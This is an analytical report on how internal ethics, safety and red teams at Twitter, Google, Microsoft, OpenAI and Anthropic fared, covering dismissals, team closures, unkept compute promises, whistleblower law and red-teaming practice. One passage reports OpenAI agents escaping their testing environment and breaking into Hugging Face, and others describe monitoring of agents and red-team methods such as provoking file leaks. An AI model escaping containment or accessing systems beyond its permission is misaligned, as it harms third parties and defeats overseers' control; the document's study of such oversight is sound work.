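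This is strong evidence that personalisation had an uneven effect, because users were assigned to timelines at random. It doesn't show the cause, which could be how users respond to different politicians rather than anything an engineer intended. Twitter kept the personalised timeline. Cropping saved a little screen space, while the timeline determined what people read and how long they stayed, so Twitter would have had to give up much more to act on a finding against the timeline.

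Only insiders, or people they let in, can run that experiment. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) later examined the same platform from outside, using sock puppets, or fake accounts, that followed a few moderately partisan politicians and news outlets. The fake accounts' recommendations quickly filled with like-minded voices. But the auditors had to compare partisan accounts with politically balanced ones, so their results can't show what users would have seen without an algorithm.

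META's least publicised change may have been more important than the cropping change. Twitter used a model to find "marginal abuse", meaning unpleasant posts that didn't break its rules. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) describes how the team analysed the model's mistakes to find which kinds of harmless post it penalised. People who write about their own identity, or who quote an insult to object to it, can use the same words as an abuser. Twitter changed the model in mid-2022, months before the paper appeared. Few users would have known that software was holding back their posts, so a campaign like the one against cropping was unlikely.

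### The end of META

Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later the company dismissed everyone on the META team except one person, who left later in November, according to Business Insider. The company was also cutting around half of its roughly 7,500 employees, mainly to save money. There is no sign that a particular finding provoked the decision, but the team lost a much larger share of its staff than the company as a whole, so the new management evidently gave its work a low priority.

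Expecting trouble, the team's members hurried to publish several papers around the time of the takeover. They used an open-access service for one on bias in moderation to avoid waiting for peer review. "We can stick a flag in the ground and say it exists," one member told *Wired*, according to Business Insider's summary of its reporting. Publishing probably preserved more of the team's influence than any internal memo would have. Fortune (2023) reports that other work was unfinished, and that former employees said it included research on political bias.

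META had support from Twitter's technology chief and permission to publish embarrassing results, but neither helped once the company changed owners. In most of the other cases, a skeptic depends on the goodwill of a few senior people, and the Twitter case shows how fast that goodwill can disappear.

### What Google's team was for

Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader the next year. Gebru was already known for showing that commercial facial recognition was less accurate for women and people with darker skin. The team studied the social effects of AI and published research that other developers could use. Its members helped invent model cards, the documentation sheets that the Munich group later used in dermatology, and co-wrote the internal-audit proposal by Raji and colleagues.

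The team was therefore part research group and part internal critic. Academic researchers expect to publish what they find unless it's wrong, while employees who criticise a product usually expect managers to decide who hears about it. The conflict between these expectations started the dispute over the paper on large language models.

Large language models are systems trained on enormous amounts of text, and Google already used one, called BERT, in its search engine. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, had encouraged Gebru to think about their possible downsides. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, she wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes its four main objections:

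- Training the models uses a great deal of energy and money, so the benefits go mainly to rich organisations while climate change hurts poorer communities most.
- The training data is too large for anyone to check properly for racist or otherwise abusive language.
- Work on ever larger models takes effort away from systems that might understand language or need less data.
- The models write so fluently that people can easily use them to deceive others.

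In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru offered to remove her own name if the company said who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had time to protect her team from the disruption.

She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in the research group, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* uses a line from that message as its subheading: "Stop writing your documents because it doesn’t make a difference". DatacenterDynamics reports that she told colleagues change couldn't come from within and they should look for ways to apply outside pressure. By then she had evidently stopped believing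 in embedded teams, though she had co-led one of the best known in the industry.

### Resignation or dismissal

Google refused the conditions and ended Gebru's employment at once. Dean told staff that the company would "accept and respect her decision to resign" (The Next Web, 2020), but Gebru said Google had fired her.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru had said she would leave if Google didn't meet her conditions, and it didn't. But Fortune (2020) reports that she had proposed to leave after a transition period, so Google didn't simply accept her offer when it made her leave immediately. Kacholia wrote that the employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because of the message to the mailing list, in which Gebru had criticized the company to colleagues, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. For someone judging whether a skeptic can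 speak freely inside a company, her exit was close enough to a dismissal.

Dean said that the paper ignored too much relevant research, particularly on making models more efficient and reducing bias, and that the team had given reviewers only a day. MIT Technology Review found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some of that research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google AI researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

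Dean's point about energy had some merit. The draft cited an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training method produced 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. In 2021 David Patterson, Dean and colleagues calculated that this was 88 times too high for the work as Google had done it. But a faulty estimate can be corrected without taking four or five employees' names off a paper. The conference, which had its own reviewers, published a version in 2021. This weakens the claim that the work was unfit to publish, although the published version may have been better than the draft.

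More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell. She had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. If this happened as Google described, any employer would have had a legitimate concern. But Mitchell was trying to document how a colleague had been treated by the same company that would judge the complaint. An evaluator employed elsewhere wouldn't have that problem.

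### What Google changed

Google changed its research review. In December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had added a review of "sensitive topics" earlier that year, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. Reuters also reported that managers had asked some authors to adopt a more positive tone. In February 2021, it reported that Google was testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and guide researchers through the review. The company also put Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, in charge of its responsible-AI research.

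A questionnaire could make the process more predictable, especially for researchers who hadn't known which papers needed extra approval. But it doesn't meet Gebru's main condition, which was to learn who had objected to her paper and why. Without knowing who objected, an author can't tell whether the objection is scientific or commercial.

There is little evidence that the paper changed Google's plans for language models. The dispute brought it far more attention than a conference paper normally gets, so Google's attempt to keep its name off the paper probably increased the paper's influence elsewhere, but may have reduced it inside the company. Bender feared that researchers would avoid similar subjects, and many of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues later interviewed mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risks they ran.

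In 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that large technology companies had been cutting responsible-AI staff. Google told Fortune that this was inaccurate and that it was still investing in its teams. Even if that is true, the size of those teams is little evidence of whether their members can publish as freely as their predecessors did.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee of the company's AI laboratory describes a more recent campaign, lasting several months, to keep its commitment against supporting killer robots. Nearly all the senior people the writer approached declined to act, including some known for their concern about ethics. Dean was a partial exception because he signed a public court brief. This is one side's account, but it suggests that people with a reputation for caution don't reliably act when a company is reconsidering what it will build.

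### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft disbanded its Ethics and Society team through reorganisation, without a public dispute. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. In October 2022 the company moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven. It eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts and while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products.

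Microsoft replied that it was still committed to responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on it, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. Former members said their job had been to show designers and engineers how those rules applied to a particular product. The reply doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a company can add people who write and enforce rules and still lose those who worked alongside designers as they made choices.

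The two sides also disagreed about whether the team had influenced the image generator in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Team members had warned that the tool could harm artists by imitating their styles, and had suggested ways to limit this. Employees said Microsoft released the tool in test countries without those measures. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch in response to the warning. Both accounts could be right if the company made some changes but not the ones the team wanted.

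### How common these problems are

Three famous companies are not enough to establish what ethics staff usually experience, but interview studies cover more workplaces. Participants in those studies describe similar obstacles even at workplaces that haven't closed an ethics team.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people, most of whom were responsible for ethics at large companies with offices in California. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations. Ali and colleagues conducted their 25 interviews later. Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, went on to lead Twitter's META team.

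| Study | Interviews | Authority | Incentives | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Staff negotiate over who can approve a project | Appraisals reward revenue, launches and clicks | Companies can blame an individual for an institutional failure |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | More senior people decide; workshop groups wanted a veto | Few measures capture the value of the work | Volunteers sometimes put their careers at risk |
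| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Product managers control time and money | Quarterly targets outweigh ethical concerns | Calling for a delay can be dangerous, especially for people from marginalised groups |

In Rakova's study, 14 of the 26 skeptics worked alone, and 11 did ethics work in addition to their official duties. Several organisations created full-time posts only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. This influence is useful but fragile, because a volunteer will probably stop if their manager wants something else done that quarter.

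Participants mentioned public embarrassment more often than any other incentive. Some of Rakova's interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The Twitter case fits this well because the company's own test had raised no concerns, while a complaint from one user led to a new study within days. This incentive also gives internal skeptics a reason to want strong external critics, since warnings about reputation aren't very convincing without them.

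Staff often struggled to express their work in the numbers their companies used. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness asked Ali's interviewees whether the target was 80% or 85%, and there was often no legal or scientific answer. Dave, one of the interviewees, had heard that everything would change if a chief executive made ethics one of the company's main performance measures. That would get attention, but a team that must hit a fairness number may improve the number without fixing the underlying problem. In the cropping study, for example, equal shares would not have given users control over their pictures.

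Product teams don't always know that their company has a responsible-AI team. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Six replies from acquaintances are far too few for an estimate, but they are consistent with an interview with a director, Siva. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias, but he said he had never needed the fairness team because his company was well managed.

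In the boldest proposal from the workshop that Rakova and colleagues organised, several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to stop an AI system, with no one able to overrule them for other reasons. This would solve the problem of authority, but it goes too far. If any of a hundred people can block a launch and each has a 2% chance of objecting mistakenly, the chance of at least one mistaken objection is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A company would soon find ways round such a rule. A veto held by a small committee, with written reasons and an appeal to the board, seems much more likely to last.

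All three studies relied mainly on ethics staff's accounts. Rakova's and Ali's teams found people partly by asking participants to recommend others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know and agree with each other, and Metcalf's sample included two outspoken employees. The interviews also predate the rush to sell chatbots. Rakova's took place in late 2019 and Ali's team did its fieldwork around 2022, so the interviews can't show whether the cuts of 2022 and 2023 weakened the remaining staff or whether newer laws have given them more authority.

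Safety researchers at AI laboratories have also had disputes over resources and departures, but they study a different subject and have often been much closer to their company's main technical work. A product ethicist at a social network typically has to persuade engineers that ethics belongs in their work at all.

### Refusals that stay quiet

News outlets report dismissals but usually not the products that a company quietly changes or abandons. Before most of the famous closures, Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. If a team changes 20 products over four years and then closes, the public may hear about one product and will almost certainly hear about the closure.

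Reuters reported in September 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide who should get loans, because the system might repeat existing biases about race and gender. Google had also blocked new features intended to read people's emotions. Microsoft had restricted software that imitates voices, and IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. In these reported cases, the companies changed their decisions, and some of the changes lost them business.

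The sources for this report included the heads of AI ethics at the three companies, who had an interest in showing that their committees worked. Still, the examples are specific enough to count as some evidence. Unlike in most of the interviewees' stories, panels of executives and other senior staff made the decisions, and people who can refuse a contract don't need to persuade a product manager to give up a launch date.

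A minority of Ali's interviewees described a similar process at their own companies. Product teams had to complete an assessment at the start of development, and if it identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. The interviewees mostly liked the process. One said it caught problems that might otherwise have been missed while many colleagues were still learning the subject. Because everybody must complete the assessment, raising an objection also no longer falls to one nervous employee.

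Ethics staff can also quietly influence which customers a company accepts. One of Metcalf's interviewees, at a company that sells software to other businesses, turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out clients. Another had taken part in a negotiation over whether to accept a client and said it was never really about ethics, but about "mechanics and politics". In both cases, outsiders would see only whether the company accepted the client, so even a full list of refusals would not show how many the ethics staff had caused.

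The unreported cases also include failures. When a product manager thanks an ethicist for a warning and launches anyway, outsiders usually don't hear about it unless the product goes wrong in public. Ali's interviewees described colleagues who politely acknowledged a criticism and said they wouldn't act on it. Because companies keep both kinds of outcome secret, outsiders have no good way to tell which is more common.

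Companies could fix a good part of this without revealing trade secrets by publishing each year how many products their reviewers examined, how many they changed or stopped, and how often an executive overruled them. The last number would be the most informative and the one companies would least want to publish. A committee that has never been overruled may be very powerful, or it may have learned not to object to anything executives want, so an auditor would also need to read some of the objections.

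## Safety researchers at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's safety researchers had advantages that most ethics staff at Twitter and Google lacked. They worked on the models themselves, and one of their leaders was a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. Even so, OpenAI closed three of their teams between 2024 and 2026, and in October 2026 it confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. Several of their methods reached the company's products, but most of these cost little or also improved the products. There is much less evidence that the researchers could get OpenAI to accept an expensive precaution.

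### A fifth of the computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend, and the team would try to do this for systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, gave themselves four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then running it on a vast scale. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the misalignment.

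This plan needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised 20% of what it had secured so far, over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that. The company set budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more precise figure in a *New Yorker* article, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its real share at 1–2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better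 hardware for profitable work.

The promise was vague, which complicates the comparison. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The *New Yorker* figure is also a share of the company's total compute, which was presumably growing. If the total had doubled since July 2023, 1–2% of it would equal 2–4% of the original amount, which is at most a fifth of what the team was due under the first schedule and four-fifths under the second. Only the third schedule fits the reported figures, but Murati apparently didn't tell Leike to wait for the fourth year.

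OpenAI had a better defence available than Murati's reported answer. It had dedicated the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute, so work outside Superalignment might have counted. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

### The departures of 2024

In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, though another said the shortage had existed from the start.

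Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024, without criticising the company. Leike resigned the next day and gave his reasons two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with the leadership about its "core priorities for quite some time". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

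Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and described a different approach to safety, with more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. So the two sides probably disagreed about which safety research was worth doing, as well as how much to spend on it.

Other researchers left more quietly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he quit in April. He said that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained by August. If a fifth of such staff left in an ordinary year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but this one lost about 14. Kokotajlo is a critic of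 the company, but Goldman names eight people who left besides him, Sutskever and Leike, so Kokotajlo's estimate is unlikely to be far off.

He couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, but thought people were "sort of individually giving up". But Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) reports that Leike joined Anthropic to lead research on much the same problems, so his departure was a bigger loss for OpenAI than for the field.

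### The exit agreements

Many people who left could not safely explain why. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing staff had to promise not to criticise the company and not to disclose that promise. If they broke the agreement or refused to sign it, they could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

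Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. Later that month OpenAI released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

The agreements make departures before May 2024 hard to interpret. A researcher who left without complaint might have been content, or might have stayed quiet to protect several years' pay. The clause could keep researchers quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it.

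### Closing a team and ending its work

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team when Leike left, but it didn't dismiss the remaining members. Two other teams had similar endings.

| Team | Formed | Closed | What happened to its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Both leaders left; about 25 others moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | October 2024 | Its leader left; others moved to other teams |
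| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | Its leader became "chief futurist"; others moved to other teams |

Some of Superalignment's work survived. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the team's former researchers had joined teams that let them work on similar projects. In June 2024, a month after the closure, OpenAI published a paper, co-written by Sutskever and Leike, on a method for finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4. Papers published that soon mostly reflect earlier work, so they are weak evidence that the company kept funding this research. But in 2026 OpenAI still employed people to study whether humans could monitor its newest models, which is closely related to Superalignment's original goal.

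There is also a reasonable argument for merging such teams. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI said it had merged the researchers into its broader research arm. That could put them closer to the people training the models, which is the usual reason for embedding a skeptic. But a merged group has no leader whose job is to demand computing power for it, and managers can move its members to other work one at a time without outsiders noticing.

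The AGI Readiness team worked on policy, which may be harder to continue elsewhere in a company. Its leader, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on how it and the rest of society should prepare for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that when he left after more than six years, he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Rosie Campbell, who was on the team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the team was particularly concerned that a few companies might control a disproportionate share of AI capability, according to Piedmont Exedra. A group that studies this question inside one of those companies is likely to need protection from its employer, and the AGI Readiness researchers lost whatever protection a separate team had given them.

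The Mission Alignment team's job was to help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission. The company called the team's closure a routine reorganisation, which is plausible for a team of six or seven people.

The best test of whether the work continued would be to compare how many people and how much computing power OpenAI devoted to it before and after each closure. Altman's description is vague. Tech Brew quotes him as telling the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

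### What the researchers changed

Safety researchers had their largest effect before Superalignment existed. In 2017, a group of them at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human preferences. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Leike worked on this method at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, which used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

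The method changed a widely used product and made the models less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions. But it also made them far more useful, so OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to adopt it. Someone would probably have developed something similar before long. The Superalignment team expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than people, because people could not reliably judge their outputs.

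CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in ChatGPT's code, is a smaller example but closer to the team's own aims. OpenAI described it in June 2024, and Leike was again a co-author. People who reviewed code with its help did better than unassisted reviewers 60% of the time. The company said it had begun building such models into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers, so the work changed a decision and, again, improved the product.

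Safety staff also produced rules that affected launches. In December 2023 a separate team published the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and the safeguards required at each level of capability. In July 2025 the company treated its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added the corresponding safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The same month Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests. OpenAI released it less than a month later and published tests in which staff had tried to make it as dangerous as possible. The public record doesn't show who asked for the delay.

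The decision rights behind these rules became somewhat stronger on paper. Altman left the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees such decisions, in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and the company said that the committee and the full board could delay a release. But Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists five senior technical staff among the committee's original members, and within a year only two of them still had the same or similar roles.

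Rules and committees don't always stop companies from skipping or rushing safety checks before a launch. Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the requirement was "just kind of completely ignored". In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its planned launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

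In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment. The case counts heavily against the influence of insiders if OpenAI's staff saw those signs and managers ignored them, but if nobody saw them, it is instead evidence of poor monitoring.

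The clearest case of staff getting executives to drop an idea didn't involve a safety team. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed getting rival countries to bid against one another to fund the company. Brockman says he wasn't serious, but the *New Yorker* reports that executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor and abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. One participant thought Altman cared more about losing staff than about the risk of causing a war.

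### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed the three mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company later called this a "significant breach of trust".

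A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking concerns about a new model, Astra, to *The Information*, a technology news site, and denied dealing with outsiders more than their jobs required. In the letter and on social media, they also described what OpenAI had told them. The table combines accounts from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

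| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The company's own investigation, and keeping models possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
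| Wang | Managing safety programmes | Opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. But it has not said publicly what information it accuses them of mishandling. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays TechCrunch's report that the company didn't directly answer when asked which policies they had broken. Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing. METR declined to comment, and no outside body is known to have reviewed the evidence.

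OpenAI objects to how Korbak and Balesni handled information, while they say it objected to how they dealt with outside evaluators. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI thought the two had told the evaluators too much. The researchers wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept his managers informed, which leaves the question of whether he had permission to share them. They also wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, Korbak could easily have broken a rule by accident, but dismissing him for it would be harsh.

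Wang's case involves different facts. She said she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI could be right about her and wrong about the other two, or the reverse, so its joint statement about all three doesn't help much in judging any one case.

Retaliation for public advocacy is possible but doesn't fit the facts especially well. All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing AI development. But more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for a slowdown, so speaking out does little to explain why OpenAI picked these three. Close contact with METR would better explain why it picked two of them. The messages between Korbak and METR, together with the rules he worked under, would probably settle his case.

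OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, for allegedly leaking information. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI denied that his security warnings to the board had led to his dismissal. In both years, the company and its researchers disagreed about how freely safety staff could consult outsiders.

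Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. A researcher who doesn't know which message led to Korbak's dismissal can stay safe only by telling evaluators less. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, since Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and other evaluators in November. But those evaluators will need employees who are willing to talk to them.

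### What the law protects

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the employees asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and training a dangerous model may be legal.

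California has since closed part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

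However, the Act protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to independent evaluators or the press, so Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not be protected. Balesni might have a stronger claim if what he told his managers concerned a catastrophic danger, but the public accounts don't give enough detail to tell. The Act also meets only some of the requests in the 2024 letter, because it doesn't protect employees who go public as a last resort.

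A simple improvement would be to add any evaluator the developer has admitted. The developer has already agreed to show these evaluators confidential material, so this would add little risk to its trade secrets.

### Whether to stay

The best-known argument for safety researchers staying at AI companies is *Ten people on the inside* (2025) by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He argued that a company unwilling to give up much for safety might still adopt measures that took little money or time if a handful of committed employees built them. For example, a manager in a hurry might accept a monitor that adds 1% to the cost of running AI agents but would never accept a six-month delay. OpenAI's record fits this fairly well. Its safety researchers got methods into products when the methods were useful or cheap, but did not get the computing power they had been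 promised.

Critics reply that safety researchers lend credibility to a company whose direction they can't change. The Superalignment pledge is good evidence for this. Leike told the *New Yorker* that announcing the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI benefited from a promise it apparently didn't keep. Researchers who stay may also come to adopt the company's views. Kokotajlo warned that staff at each company tend to conclude that their company winning the race would be good for humanity. Brundage said that people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype, so he expected to be more convincing from outside.

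Both arguments depend on who is deciding. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI has heard of a junior researcher who builds monitors, so that person's presence adds very little to the company's credibility. A co-founder who leads a famous team adds much more, but may also be the only person who can win an argument about resources. The case for leaving is therefore strongest for prominent people who have lost their influence, which seems to have described Leike well by May 2024.

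Employees can also use the possibility of leaving as leverage, as they did when executives discussed setting countries against one another. They have this leverage only while they are employed at the company and can afford to leave, which is another reason the old exit agreements mattered.

The evidence would strongly favour staying if internal records showed that safety staff had won a safeguard managers first rejected and that it then caught something dangerous, or if testing time or safeguards were cut after particular people left. The case for leaving would be stronger if regulators or recruits said the safety teams had reassured them while managers were refusing those teams' requests, or if the company behaved no differently after its critics left. The departures of 2024 offer a rough test, but OpenAI changed so much in the same period that their effect would be hard to isolate. Kokotajlo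 thought he had probably made a positive difference, and that he should have left sooner.

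## Internal red teams at Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI's safety researchers mostly built methods and hoped managers would adopt them. Anthropic and Microsoft also employ people whose job is to break the company's own systems or find flaws in its arguments that they are safe. Microsoft's red team has existed since 2018 and has documented faults that product teams then fixed. Anthropic's red team has criticised the company's reports on the dangers of its models, and the company published one of those critiques. There is much less evidence that either team could stop a release.

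### How a red team works

An embedded ethicist usually offers questions and recommendations, and the developers decide whether they are convincing. A red-teamer tries to give colleagues a failure they can reproduce. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) says that Microsoft's team includes the steps to reproduce the failure in each finding. An engineer who reproduces it may still think it unimportant, but can't easily deny that it exists.

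An ethicist might warn in a meeting that an image generator will rely on gender stereotypes. Microsoft's team tested for this by writing prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning their sex, running each prompt 50 times, and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. With 50 images, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 14 percentage points, so the test can reveal a strong stereotype but could easily miss a mild one.

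The work goes in a cycle. In a hypothetical example, a company claims that its office assistant never shows employees files they don't have permission to read. This claim is specific enough that a test could refute it, unlike the claim that the assistant is "responsible".

The red team then tries to disprove the claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the possible harm and working backwards to how it could happen. Suppose the team finds a request that makes the assistant reveal a restricted salary file in 6 of 100 tries. Its report gives the request, the failure rate, the probable weakness and the harm that could follow. The engineers repeat the request, confirm the leak and change how the assistant checks permissions.

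The retest is easy to do badly, because a language model can respond differently each time. If the change had done nothing, the chance of 50 clean tries in a row would be

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%,

so 50 clean tries are good evidence that it did something. But if the change had only cut the failure rate to 1%, the chance of 50 clean tries would be about 60%. The team would need 299 in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It should also try similar requests, in case the engineers fixed only the one in the report.

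A fix can also create new weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend several rounds of testing and repair, which they call "break-fix cycles". They report that Microsoft used these cycles on its Phi-3 language models.

### Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to extend its existing security testing. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team tested more than 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations, covering language models and the assistants and plug-ins built on them. It focused on security at first and later spent more time on harmful content. Because the team couldn't test so many products by hand, it built a tool called PyRIT that generates test inputs and scores the responses. The team still relies on people for specialised subjects such as medicine, and for judging how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

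One of the team's main findings is that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, or better. Another is that testers who examine only the model can miss serious faults in the software around it. The team also found that larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to misuse. The company did the final training of its Phi-3.5 models only in English, but their safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

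The clearest case of a finding that led to a fix involved a service that used AI to process videos. The red team discovered that an outdated component could let a malicious upload reach internal resources that the user had no right to see. The service's developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The isolation limits the damage if the component has another flaw.

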